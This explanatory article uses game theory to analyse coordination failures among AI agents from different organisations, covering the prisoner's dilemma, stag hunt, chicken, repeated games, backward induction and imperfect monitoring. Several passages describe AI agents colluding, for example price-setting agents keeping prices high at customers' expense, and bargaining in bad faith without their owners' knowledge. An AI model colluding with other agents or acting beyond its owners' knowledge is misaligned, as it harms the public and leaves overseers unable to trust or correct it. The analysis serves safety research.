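# When AI Systems Must Act Once, Unseen and with Little Communication: Why Coordination Fails and How Repeated Interaction Differs

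## AI systems that act once, at the same time and unseen: the basic terms

Coordination failure among AI systems is a bad joint result of choices that each system had good reason to make. Researchers study it with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The subject has become more practical as companies deploy AI agents that interact with other companies' agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes such an agent as a language model inside a software loop, where it plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and repeats.

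Suppose a haulage firm and a warehouse operator share a booking system, and each has an agent that maintains its side. Both agents have an update ready that changes how the system stores delivery times. Each agent has tested its own update successfully on the current system. If only one agent deploys, its firm gets the format it prefers, and the other firm has the minor inconvenience of adapting its software. If neither deploys, both firms keep working with the old format. If both deploy in the same hour, the updates corrupt each other's records, and lorries arrive for goods that nobody has packed. Each agent must decide before it can see the other's decision, and the firms have no time to confer.

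Testing each agent's update separately could not have caught this failure. Reid and colleagues warn of such failures, which arise between agents and which no single organisation's controls can address. A company that governs every agent in a system can change any of them. When several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment, none of them can change every agent, and on the open internet there may be no common authority.

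### Agents, payoffs and equilibrium

Here, an agent is an AI system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, alongside other such systems. A payoff is a number that records how well an outcome serves that goal. The goal need not be selfish. An agent that schedules hospital operations so that patients are treated quickly can run into the same problem as an agent that tries to make money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes more generally that the members of a group may all do worse by rationally pursuing their goals, whatever those are, than if they had not.

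A strategy is a complete plan of what an agent will do in every situation it could face in the game. For an agent that acts once and sees nothing beforehand, the plan is a single choice or a set of probabilities for choosing among its options. In a longer game, the plan can include conditions such as "wait, unless the other side deployed yesterday", which is how repetition can sustain cooperation.

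A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium is stable in this sense, but its outcome may be bad. The social optimum is the outcome with the highest total payoff to the agents. Finding it requires adding the agents' payoffs together, so the payoffs must measure amounts on a common scale, whereas an equilibrium only requires each agent to compare its own payoffs.

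Instead of adding up the agents' payoffs, one could rank outcomes by how well the worst-off agent does, or by multiplying the agents' gains so that lopsided results count for less. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared these three measures in *GT-HarmBench*, a collection of 1,535 high-stakes scenarios for testing language models. They found that the best outcomes were the same under all three in 90% of the scenarios, and that all the differences came from a single game, chicken.

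### Four games

Four small games cover most of the difficulties. Each has two agents with two choices apiece.

| Game | The two choices | Both make the first choice | One of each | Both make the second choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | cooperate or defect | 3, 3 | cooperator 0, defector 5 | 1, 1 |
| Stag hunt | adopt a safety practice or skip it | 4, 4 | adopter 0, the other 3 | 3, 3 |
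| Chicken | yield or hold firm | 3, 3 | yielder 1, the other 5 | 0, 0 |
| Anti-coordination | server A or server B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, if the other agent cooperates, defecting yields 5 and cooperating yields 3. If the other defects, defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0. Defection is better either way, so it strictly dominates cooperation. Both agents therefore defect and get a total of 2, when they could have had 6 by cooperating. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. A situation in which each agent gains by not cooperating, though all do better if all cooperate, is called a social dilemma. In one of Cobben and colleagues' scenarios, two rival states decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment. Each state would most like to be the only one that accelerates and fears being the only one that holds back.

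The exact payoffs affect the social optimum more than the temptation to defect. If the lone defector received 7 instead of 5, each agent would reason as before, but the total payoff would now be highest when one agent defects and the other cooperates.

The stag hunt takes its name from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a deer only together, while any of them can catch a hare alone. In a version closer to AI, two firms' agents can each run a slow and costly check on the transactions between them, and the check catches errors only if both run it. Each agent gets 4 if both run the check, 0 if it runs the check alone, and 3 if it skips the check, whatever the other does. These payoffs come from *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001). Both running the check and both skipping it are Nash equilibria, and both agents prefer the first. Neither agent gains by skipping the check when the other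 runs it, but an agent may still skip it if it doubts that the other will run it. As Skyrms puts it, what is rational for one player "depends on his beliefs about what the other will choose".

The haulage firm and the warehouse operator were playing Chicken, in which deploying is holding firm and waiting is yielding. Both waiting is not an equilibrium, because an agent that expects the other to wait gets 5 by deploying and only 3 by waiting. The outcomes in which exactly one deploys are equilibria, because the agent that waits gets 1 but would get 0 if it deployed too. The combined payoff is 6 whether both wait (3 + 3) or only one does (5 + 1). Cobben and colleagues compared three measures that disagreed because of a tie like this, and the two measures other than the total favour the outcome in which both yield.

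Chicken has a third equilibrium, in which the agents choose at random. If each agent waits with probability *q*, the other agent's expected payoff is 3*q* + 1(1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*, from waiting and 5*q* from deploying. The two are equal when *q* is one third, so if each agent deploys with probability two thirds, neither can gain by changing its odds alone. At this equilibrium, both agents deploy and corrupt the records in four cases out of nine, or about 44% of the time. Their average payoff is 5/3 each, compared with 3 each if both waited.

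In the anti-coordination game, two agents each send a large job to one of two servers. The jobs run if they go to different servers and stall if they go to the same one. The agents have exactly the same goal and two equally good ways to achieve it. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) defines a robust action as one that secures coordination whatever the other agent chooses. A weaker version secures it against every rational choice the other agent might make. Neither agent has a robust action of either sort in the server game, so both can act rationally and still choose the same server.

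A real situation can fit more than one standard game. Cobben and colleagues had a language model go through the 1,612 entries of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of possible harms from AI. It classed 604 of them as strategic interactions between several parties, and each of these fitted about three of six standard games on average. The researchers deliberately made the sorting inclusive, so the figure probably overstates the ambiguity, but some of it is real. In the safety practice example, the stag hunt would become a prisoner's dilemma if an agent that skips the check while its partner runs it gained 5 instead of 3, perhaps by winning customers with faster service. Trusting the partner to run the check would then no longer be enough reason for an agent to run it too. Two analysts can agree on everything except that payoff and so recommend different remedies.

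### Unsafe outcomes and three ways to fail

In these games, a joint outcome is unsafe when it does harm that checking each agent alone would not have revealed. An update that breaks the booking system by itself does not qualify, because an ordinary test would find it. An outcome that falls short of the social optimum is not necessarily unsafe, since agents can waste an opportunity without hurting anyone. An outcome can also be the agents' social optimum and still be unsafe, because it maximizes only the agents' total payoff and leaves out everyone else.

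Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva, in a 2025 essay for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, imagine a group of agents that run an experiment with dangerous pathogens. No single agent is faulty, but they fail to coordinate on how to uphold the biosafety standards, and the pathogens escape. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports a driving experiment in which one model was trained to make way for ambulances on the right, as in the United States, and another to do so on the left, as in India. Either rule works among drivers who share it, but together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated encounters, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training.

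Developers have mostly tested their systems one at a time. The SIPRI essay notes that no framework requires or enables laboratories to find out what happens when their agents interact. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that developers also do not currently train agents built on language models to handle strategic interactions with competing or hostile agents.

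Hammond and colleagues sort the failures by what the agents want and whether their cooperation is desirable. Miscoordination is a bad joint outcome among agents whose goals are compatible. In the strict case, the agents rank all outcomes identically, like team-mates who win or lose together. Two agents that want the same single prize are rivals, even though their wishes look alike. The server game fits the strict case, but the stag hunt does not quite, because an agent that adopts alone fares differently from its partner. Hammond and colleagues also apply the term to settings with a substantial common interest, which include the stag hunt.

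Conflict is the corresponding failure among agents whose goals partly differ. Hammond and colleagues define it as any outcome off the Pareto frontier, meaning that one agent could do better without another doing worse. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma and mutual refusal to yield in chicken are both conflicts by this definition. Exploitation is not, because when one agent defects and gets 5 while its victim gets 0, every outcome that is better for the victim is worse for the defector. The definition covers waste, so fairness has to be assessed separately.

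Collusion is cooperation that harms others or defeats the purpose of the setting. In a prisoner's dilemma, you can't tell from the payoffs alone whether cooperation is collusion. Suppose the two agents set prices for rival shops, and "cooperate" means keeping prices high. The payoff table is unchanged and 3, 3 is still the agents' best total, but customers now pay higher prices, so the public has reason to hope that both agents defect.

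Hammond and colleagues think it reasonable to expect miscoordination to become rarer as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. They see no similar reason for optimism about conflict and collusion, which stem from the agents' goals and which more capable agents may make worse. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that an agent can bargain in bad faith or drift into collusion without its owner asking for this or knowing about it. The owners' intentions are therefore a poor guide to which kind of failure will occur.

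### Four conditions that can come apart

The booking case combined four conditions, and it is easy to run them together.

An interaction is one-shot if it has a single round of choices, after which no agent can respond to what the others did. In a repeated interaction, the same agents face the same kind of choice again and can base later choices on earlier ones.

Choices are simultaneous if each agent chooses without knowing the others' choices, even if one chooses first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of two businesses planning marketing campaigns. One may commit months before the other, but the game is simultaneous if neither knows what the other has committed to. Similarly, the haulage firm's agent could have deployed at 9:00 and the warehouse's agent at 9:50. As long as the second could not see what the first had done, it faced the same choice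 as if both had acted at the same time.

Communication is limited if the agents can exchange few or no messages before they act, or cannot rely on the messages arriving. Strategic uncertainty means that an agent does not know what the others will do, even when it knows the rules and all the payoffs.

Any of these conditions can occur without the others. If two agents each pick a maintenance window every night without knowing the other's pick, and read the results every morning, their game is both simultaneous and repeated. If they never see the results, the game still repeats, but they have nothing to respond to. Monitoring is the term for what agents can learn about one another's past actions and how reliably they can learn it, and it varies independently of the number of rounds. A game can also be one-shot and fully visible, as when one agent deploys and the other checks the system log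 before making its only move.

Agents that can exchange messages can't necessarily see each other's actions. An agent can announce that it will wait and then deploy. Game theorists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that don't directly affect payoffs and bind no one. Two agents may exchange many such messages and still choose without seeing what the other does. Conversely, agents with no channel for messages may be able to read every action in a shared log.

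Strategic uncertainty is the least tied to the others. It makes no difference in the prisoner's dilemma, where defection gives each agent a higher payoff whatever the other does, so agents that know only their own payoffs still reach the bad outcome. In the stag hunt, it is the only obstacle to cooperation. It can persist even after many observed rounds, because an agent's past actions do not guarantee its next one.

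Distinguishing the conditions matters because each has its own remedy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussing many-player dilemmas, treats having only two moves, moving simultaneously and playing only once as separate simplifications, and says that dropping any one of them may make cooperation possible. Its example is a woman with a garden beside a lake that fertiliser pollutes. She decides each month how much to use, after seeing what her neighbours did and how the lake responded. AI agents will often be in her position. Hammond and colleagues expect lack of communication to cause failure in fewer settings with language models, because they communicate easily. It can still do so where decisions must be made in a split second or communication takes too many resources, and in those cases several of the conditions are likely to occur together.

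Uncertainty about what another agent will do is different from uncertainty about the payoffs. The warehouse's agent may know exactly how much the haulage firm would lose from a corrupted record and still not know whether the haulage firm's agent will deploy. Or it may not know the size of the loss, in which case it cannot tell whether it is in a game of chicken. An agent that does not know what another stands to lose will find it hard to predict what the other will do, but learning the payoffs may not help. In the server game, both agents can know every payoff, and know that the other knows them, and be no closer to choosing different servers. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) treats the two problems separately in games of some 200 rounds. Agents that start without knowing the payoffs must learn them while settling on a joint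 course of play, and they settle more slowly and less steadily than agents that know the payoffs from the start. An agent that acts only once has no earlier rounds to learn from.

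## Single-step interactions and what later rounds add

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, defection gives an agent a higher payoff whatever the other agent does. Self-interested agents have a reason to cooperate only if one of the several premises behind this result fails. Adding rounds removes the premise that an agent's choice has no later consequences. How much this helps depends on how likely the agents are to meet again, what they know about each other and whether they can recover from a failure.

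### The argument for defecting once

Suppose two companies' agents use the same database, which slows down under heavy queries. Each agent can limit its queries (cooperate) or send as many as it likes (defect). The payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. The argument for defecting runs as follows:

1. The payoffs include everything the agent cares about.
2. The agents choose independently, so neither choice influences the other or gives any sign of it.
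3. Nothing that happens later depends on what the agents do now.
4. If the other agent cooperates, defecting pays 5 and cooperating pays 3. If the other agent defects, defecting pays 1 and cooperating pays 0.
5. The agent should therefore defect.

Recent language models act as the argument recommends: Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, found that they consistently defect in single-shot dilemmas.

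Both agents can end up defecting even if only one is tempted to exploit the other. Suppose one company's agent would rather cooperate with a cooperator than exploit it, while the other agent has the usual payoffs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both still defect if each knows the other's preferences and knows that the other is rational. The cooperative agent can work out that its partner will defect, so its best reply is to defect too.

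The premise about payoffs is the easiest to get wrong, because an analyst may count money or processing time and leave out the rest of an agent's goal. Suppose each agent values a point for the other at a fraction *w* of a point for itself. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + 3*w* and defecting is worth 5, so cooperating is better if *w* is above 2/3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5*w* and defecting is worth 1 + *w*, so cooperating is better if *w* is above 1/4. Agents with *w* above 2/3 therefore always cooperate. If *w* is between 1/4 and 2/3, each agent prefers to defect against a cooperator and cooperate with a defector, which makes this a game of chicken. Moderate concern for others thus replaces one coordination problem with another. The original argument is still valid, but its premise about payoffs is false for these agents.

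The independence premise fails if the agents' choices are linked. Some philosophers argue that two identical reasoners should cooperate because they are bound to choose alike, though others reply that neither choice causes the other. Choices are more commonly linked because one agent sees the other's move before choosing, but this does not by itself secure cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes David Hume's example of two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Both would gain from helping each other, but the farmer whose corn ripens first will have no reason to help in return once his own harvest is in. His neighbour foresees this and stays at home, and both lose their harvests. Moving in turn does solve the problem in the stag hunt, because an agent that sees its partner run the safety check does best to run it too.

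Unlike farmers, a program can read another program before it moves. The philosopher Peter Danielson built a program that cooperates with copies of itself and with programs that always cooperate, and defects against programs that always defect. But if two such programs must each work out what the other will do before acting, they may loop forever and never move.

The argument also relies on there being only two options, defecting and cooperating. Suppose either agent can switch to a private backup database, which gives both a payoff of 2. Switching is then a better reply to a defector than defecting, so mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium. But defecting is still the best reply to a cooperator, so mutual cooperation is still not an equilibrium either.

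The remaining premise is that the players will not interact again. In 1950 the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma 100 times in a row, and the players did not always defect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Nash commented that this was not evidence against defecting in a single round. A hundred linked rounds are a different game because a player's move can affect how the other plays later. An agent that meets a partner only once can also be in a repeated game, if its company will deal with the partner's company again and the agent's goal takes account of that.

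### When the next round is likely enough

After each round, the agents play again with continuation probability δ and otherwise stop for good, so they play 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. Suppose each agent sees every past move accurately and follows a strategy called grim, cooperating until somebody defects and then defecting forever.

If both cooperate throughout, each expects 3 now, 3 more with probability δ, 3 more with probability δ², and so on. The sum is 3/(1 − δ). An agent that defects now gets 5 in this round and then 1 in every later round, because its partner stops cooperating. It expects 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is worthwhile if

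3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. The defector gains 2 once (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). The expected loss therefore cancels the gain if there is, on average, at least one later round, and a continuation probability of 1/2 gives an average of exactly one.

| Continuation probability δ | Average number of rounds | Expected total from cooperating | Expected total from defecting now |
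|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 4.29 | 5.43 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 15 | 9 |

An agent cannot do better by cooperating for a while and defecting later, because the chance of another round is always δ and so it faces the same comparison each time. The threat of punishment is also credible, because once one agent has begun to defect forever, the other gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Grim strategies are therefore subgame-perfect when δ is at least 1/2, meaning that no agent could gain by departing from its strategy at any point in the game, including points reached only after someone has deviated.

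The threshold depends on the payoffs and on the pattern of play the agents are trying to sustain. If a lone defector got 9 instead of 5, the gain from defecting would be 6 and δ would have to be at least 3/4. With the original payoffs, the agents could instead alternate, with one cooperating and the other defecting each round. An agent whose turn it is to cooperate expects 5δ/(1 − δ²) if it does so and 1/(1 − δ) if it refuses and both defect from then on, so cooperating is better when δ is above 1/4. At δ = 0.3, taking turns is still an equilibrium but mutual cooperation is not, though taking turns yields a total of 5 per round instead of 6.

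### Which outcomes repetition can support

Grim strategies support one good outcome, but repetition allows many others. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a general version of a result that game theorists had long known. In a two-player game, a player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the other player can hold it. If both players are patient enough, any combination of average payoffs that the game can produce and that gives each player more than its minimax payoff can be achieved in some subgame-perfect equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game. A continuation probability close to 1 has the same effect as patience.

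In the database example, an agent can always secure 1 by defecting, so its minimax payoff is 1. The possible equilibria therefore include both agents cooperating for ever. They also include an arrangement in which both cooperate in half of the rounds, and one agent defects while its partner cooperates in the other half. The favoured agent averages 4 and its partner 1.5. The partner accepts this because it would get only 1 if the arrangement ended.

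The theorem assumes that the players know the payoffs, can observe one another's past actions and face no known final round. With three or more players, it also requires that their payoffs can vary separately. Punishing a deviator may lower the other players' own payoffs, and they will do it only if they can expect a reward that the deviator does not share. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example with three players who always receive the same payoff, so no such reward is possible. Repeated play then cannot sustain some low payoffs that the theorem would otherwise allow.

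A temporary punishment can be enough to deter deviation. In the two-player proof, the players punish each other for a fixed number of rounds after a deviation, then return to the original plan. Any deviation during the punishment restarts it. In the database example with δ = 0.8, two rounds of mutual defection are enough because they reduce a defector's expected payoff by 2 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.64 = 2.88, which is more than the 2 it gains by defecting. A single round would reduce it by only 1.6.

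Repeated interaction does not guarantee cooperation. Two agents that always defect are also in equilibrium, because neither can gain by cooperating with a partner that will defect regardless. In *Cooperation and Bounded Recall*, Aumann and Sorin (1989) stress that the problem persists even when the players have the same payoffs. In their example, both players get 2 if they coordinate on one action and 1 if they coordinate on another, yet coordinating on the worse action forever is still an equilibrium. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* cites earlier experiments in which people who played only a few repeated games often failed to settle on an equilibrium, because some tried to establish cooperation while others defected.

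### When both agents know the last round

Suppose the two companies have contracted to share the database for exactly ten nights. The tenth night is the last, so the one-shot argument applies and both agents defect. On the ninth night, both know that they will defect on the tenth whatever they do now, so cooperating brings no later benefit and they defect then too. The same reasoning applies to the eighth night, and so on back to the first. This argument is called backward induction, and it would also apply to a contract for a thousand nights.

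Backward reasoning even seems to work if the agents know only that the game must end by some distant date. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a shopkeeper and a customer who can be sure they will never make more than a trillion transactions. If that limit is common knowledge, they can reason backwards from it. Something similar can happen if both agents know in advance that the probability of continuing will fall and stay low enough from some round on. They can then calculate when the prospect of future rounds will stop deterring defection, and reason backwards from that point. Two agents that both know when one of them is due to be replaced might be in this position.

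Critics doubt the step from one round to the one before. After nine nights of cooperation, an agent might not expect its partner to reason its way to defection, since the partner has just spent nine nights doing what the argument rules out. *Backward-Induction Arguments* (2022) defends the original conclusion for ideally rational players, if that means players who would remain rational and well informed whatever had happened, but adds that this implies little about ordinary, imperfect ones. People tend to cooperate in long games of known length until the last few rounds.

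The unravelling also depends on the final round having only one equilibrium. If it has several, the agents can use the choice between them as a reward or a punishment. In the game of chicken over the booking system, both agents get 3 if they wait, while a lone deployer gets 5 and the other agent gets 1. If the game lasts exactly three nights, the agents could both wait on the first night and then take turns deploying, for a total of 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 each. An agent that deploys alone on the first night must wait on the other two, so it gets only 5 + 1 + 1 = 7. Since play on each of the last two nights is an equilibrium, neither agent has a reason to depart from the plan. Benoît and Krishna (1998) derive folk theorems for finite and infinite games from a single model. Cooperation can survive a known end if the players can still threaten each other severely enough near it.

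### How a little doubt restores cooperation

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, found another way to stop the unravelling. Suppose the warehouse's agent and the haulage firm's agent play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. The haulage firm's agent is an ordinary payoff-maximizer, but the warehouse's agent thinks there is a small probability ε that its partner can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move.

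If the haulage agent defects after its partner has cooperated, it reveals that it is not a tit-for-tat player. Backward induction then applies to all the remaining rounds, and both agents defect to the end. The haulage agent would give up all future cooperation for a single gain. While many rounds remain, it does better to act as a tit-for-tat player would, which gives the warehouse's agent a reason to cooperate. Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit that depends on ε but not on the length of the game, so in a long enough game nearly all rounds are cooperative.

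With the payoffs of the database example, their formula implies that the haulage agent will certainly imitate tit-for-tat as long as more than 6/ε + 2 rounds remain. That threshold is 62 rounds if ε is 10% and 602 if ε is 1%. They note that such bounds are not tight, so cooperation may last longer than the formula guarantees. In a ten-round game, however, the formula does not guarantee any cooperation at either level of doubt.

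Cooperation can continue even if the warehouse's agent knows that the haulage agent is an ordinary maximizer, provided the haulage agent isn't sure that the warehouse's agent knows this, because the haulage agent's rationality is then not common knowledge. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds also makes cooperation possible. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the 1982 model experimentally and found that it predicted behaviour well.

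The result is sensitive to what the agents suspect. Aumann and Sorin object that the theorem assumes tit-for-tat as well as deriving it. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that changing the kind of irrationality players suspect can support any of the outcomes in the folk theorem, good or bad, however small the probability of that irrationality. Kreps and colleagues found that if each player merely suspects that the other might enjoy mutual cooperation, cooperation is possible but no longer certain. The agents' cooperation also depends on their doubt about each other, which two AI agents might remove if they could inspect each other thoroughly.

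### What later rounds supply

Later rounds give agents a reason to behave well now, information about their partner, and a chance to repair mistakes. Agents can have one of these without the others. For example, an agent that learns its partner's habits in the second-to-last round has gained information, but it has only one round left in which to reward or punish that partner.

The threat of punishment can even keep agents from returning to cooperation after a mistake. If two agents both follow the grim strategy and one defects by accident, they then both defect forever and get 1 per round instead of 3. Two tit-for-tat players do better, but they do not recover either. The victim retaliates in the next round just as the other agent goes back to cooperating, and they keep taking turns defecting, with an average of 2.5 each, until another accident happens. A strategy called win-stay, lose-shift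 cooperates if both agents made the same move in the last round and defects if they made different ones. After an accident, two such agents both defect once and then both return to cooperation. However, an agent that always defects can exploit this strategy in every other round.

Nobody in a pure coordination game is tempted to misbehave, so agents need information and a chance to try again rather than incentives to behave well. When two agents must send their jobs to different servers, for example, neither gains from a collision, so threatening to punish collisions is pointless. *Learning How to Cooperate* (Crawford and Haller, 1990) studies how players with identical preferences can use precedents to reach coordination and keep it. A simple method is for each agent to choose at random until they succeed and then repeat its last choice. With two servers, they collide in the first round half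 of the time, but the chance that they still have not coordinated after five rounds is 1 in 32, or about 3%.

Goyal and Janssen (1996) explain in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?* how agents that must make the same choice can do better still with three options. Suppose two agents must put their files on the same one of three servers and have not agreed on an order for the servers. Each picks at random. If they pick different servers, both choose the third in the next round. They are certain to match by the second round, whereas agents with only two servers can never be certain of matching by any given round.

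Goyal and Janssen also point out a gap in the two-option method. After one success, an agent might repeat its choice, or it might reason that the two agents should now alternate. Either rule fits what has happened so far and would work if both agents followed it, but if one repeats and the other alternates, they fail in the next round. More successes don't remove this problem, because more than one rule will always fit a finite record. Goyal and Janssen conclude that agents need some convention before they can learn another. Agents from one developer may well share such a convention, but agents from different developers might not.

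The stag hunt lies between these cases. Doubt about the partner is the only obstacle to cooperation, so an agent may need to use one round to teach its partner that it can be trusted in later ones. Suppose both agents have been skipping the check, which gives them 3 each per round, and one knows that its partner copies its previous move. If that agent starts running the check, it gets 0 in the first round and 4 in every later one. This is worth more than continuing to skip the check if 4δ/(1 − δ) exceeds 3/(1 − δ), so δ must be above 3/4.

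Aumann and Sorin describe repetition as "interacting, teaching, learning" and identify conditions under which it leads to the best outcome. Their theorem covers two-player games in which one pair of payoffs is better for both players than any other, as in the stag hunt. Each player must attach a small probability to the other being an automaton that remembers only a limited number of past moves, and must not rule out any automaton that always plays the same action. In a long enough game, every equilibrium in which the players do not randomize gives them close to the best payoffs. The limit on memory is essential because a player who feared that a single experiment might be punished forever would not dare to find out whether a better arrangement was possible.

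### When a failure cannot be undone

All these benefits depend on there being a next round after something goes wrong. Suppose that one agent's defection disables the other, perhaps by permanently destroying its data. The victim can no longer respond. Let the defector get 5 in the round when it defects and *x* in each later round, when it is on its own. Cooperation is worthwhile only if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + *x*δ/(1 − δ),

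which means that δ(5 − *x*) must be at least 2. If *x* is 1, the threshold is 1/2, as it was before. If *x* is 3 or more, no continuation probability below 1 is high enough. An agent that does as well without its partner as with it has no reason to spare it, however long the relationship might have lasted. On the other hand, if *x* is 0, because the defector also loses everything when the interaction ends, the threshold falls to 0.4. Irreversible harm thus removes the threat of retaliation, but it can leave another deterrent in place if the aggressor needs its victim.

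In a coordination game, trial and error is useless if a failure is irreversible. If a collision between the two jobs wiped both companies' records, agents that chose at random until they succeeded would have a 50% chance of losing the records on the first attempt, with no later chance to use what they had learned. Even agents that interact every day may therefore be in the same position as one-shot players with regard to the failure that matters most. More rounds can also increase the risk of such a failure. If each round carries an independent 1% chance of one, the agents have only a 37% chance of getting through 100 rounds without it.

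Cooperation can be irreversible too. In *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, Lockwood and Thomas (2002) studied a repeated game in which two players choose how much to cooperate and can never reduce that level. One of their examples is disarmament, since complex weapons may be hard to rebuild once destroyed. Irreversibility helps because neither side can undo its cooperation. But it also takes away the usual punishment for cheating, because a side that has disarmed cannot rearm in response. It can only refuse to disarm further.

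Each side therefore has to keep something back, and cooperation can only rise gradually. Lockwood and Thomas give an example in which a player's payoff is its partner's level of cooperation minus half the square of its own. Their joint payoff is highest when both choose 1. With a discount factor of 0.8, which plays the same role as a continuation probability of 0.8, the best symmetric equilibrium starts at 0.4 and approaches 0.8 without ever reaching it. If both players went straight to 1, neither would have anything left to withhold, so each would do better by staying at 0 while the other cooperated.

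## Acting without seeing what others have done

The strategies that sustain cooperation in a repeated game require each agent to respond to what the other did. An agent cannot respond to an action it cannot see, however recent. How much harm this does depends on the game. Seeing the other agent's move once is enough to prevent a failure in some games, but makes no difference in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

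### Hidden and visible first moves

Game theorists use information sets to describe what an agent can see. An information set is a group of situations that the agent cannot tell apart when it has to choose, so it must choose the same way in all of them, or randomize with the same odds.

Suppose again that the haulage firm's agent acts at 9:00 and the warehouse's agent at 9:50. If the warehouse's agent cannot see whether the haulage agent deployed or waited, both situations belong to one information set, and the warehouse's agent has only two plans: deploy or wait. If it can read an accurate log, each situation is a separate information set, and it has four plans, because it can also copy the haulage agent's move or do the opposite. A lack of memory limits an agent's plans in the same way, since a language model that receives no history of past rounds cannot treat the tenth round differently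 from the first.

Revealing the first move changes the equilibria of three of the four games. In the right-hand column below, the first agent knows that the second will see its move and respond rationally.

| Game | First move hidden | First move visible |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both defect (1, 1) | Both defect (1, 1) |
| Stag hunt | Both run the check (4, 4), both skip it (3, 3), or both choose at random (3 each on average) | Both run the check (4, 4) |
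| Chicken | One deploys and the other waits (5 and 1), or both choose at random (5/3 each on average) | The first deploys and the second waits (5, 1) |
| Anti-coordination | They use different servers (1, 1), or both choose at random (1/2 each on average) | They use different servers (1, 1) |

In the server game, the second agent picks whichever server the first left free. This works even if the first agent doesn't know the second exists. If the agents had to use the same server, the second could just as easily match the first. In the stag hunt, the first agent also has to know that its partner is watching. If it doesn't, it may skip the laborious check, and its partner will see this and skip it too.

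Visibility also prevents the crash in chicken, but it favours the agent that moves first. The haulage agent can deploy at 9:00, knowing that the warehouse's agent will see this and wait, because waiting gives it 1 and deploying would give it 0. If neither could see the other and both chose at random, the warehouse's agent would average 5/3. Being able to read the log therefore leaves it worse off, even though the two agents' combined payoff rises from 10/3 to 6. It might gain by refusing to read the log and making sure the haulage agent knew this, but that would put the records at risk again. Both agents also have a reason to hurry, and if they deploy within the same few seconds, neither sees the other in time.

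A slow log can be worse than no log. Suppose entries take an hour to appear. At 9:50 the log is empty whether the haulage agent deployed at 9:00 or waited, so the two situations are again in the same information set. If the warehouse's agent doesn't know about the delay, it will take the empty log as evidence that it can safely deploy.

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, seeing the first move does not help agents cooperate, just as it did not help Hume's farmers, because the second agent's best reply is to defect whether the first cooperated or defected.

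### How much agents need to see in a repeated game

When the prisoner's dilemma is repeated, an agent that defects can lose its partner's future cooperation, but only if the partner finds out. Suppose the two agents that share a database cannot see each other's queries. If one of them defects, an alarm alerts both with probability *q* at the end of the round. There are no false alarms. Both agents cooperate until the first alarm and defect forever after it.

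The agents must also be unable to work out from their own results what their partner did. An agent that saw that it had received 0 instead of 3 would know at once that its partner had defected. The payoffs are therefore best read as averages. On any given night, queries may run slowly for reasons unrelated to the partner, or an agent may not learn how well it did until much later.

An agent that defects gains 5 − 3 = 2 in the current round. With probability *q*, the alarm sounds and it loses 3 − 1 = 2 in every later round. As before, δ is the chance of another round, so the expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is worthwhile if

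δ*q*(3 − 1)/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 − 3,

which simplifies to *q* ≥ (1 − δ)/δ. If δ is 0.8, *q* must be at least 0.25. An alarm that misses three defections out of four is then still good enough. An agent that defects and escapes detection faces the same comparison in the next round, so it cannot beat the condition by defecting repeatedly until the alarm sounds.

| Continuation probability δ | Lowest detection probability that supports cooperation |
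|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 67% |
| 0.8 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 5% |

A long relationship can thus make up for poor monitoring, because an agent has more to lose if its defection is detected. But if there is no monitoring (*q* = 0), an agent gains by defecting in every round and is never punished, so no continuation probability below 1 is high enough to sustain cooperation.

Agents also need better monitoring when the temptation to defect is larger. If a lone defector got 9 instead of 5, the alarm would have to catch at least three out of four defections at δ = 0.8.

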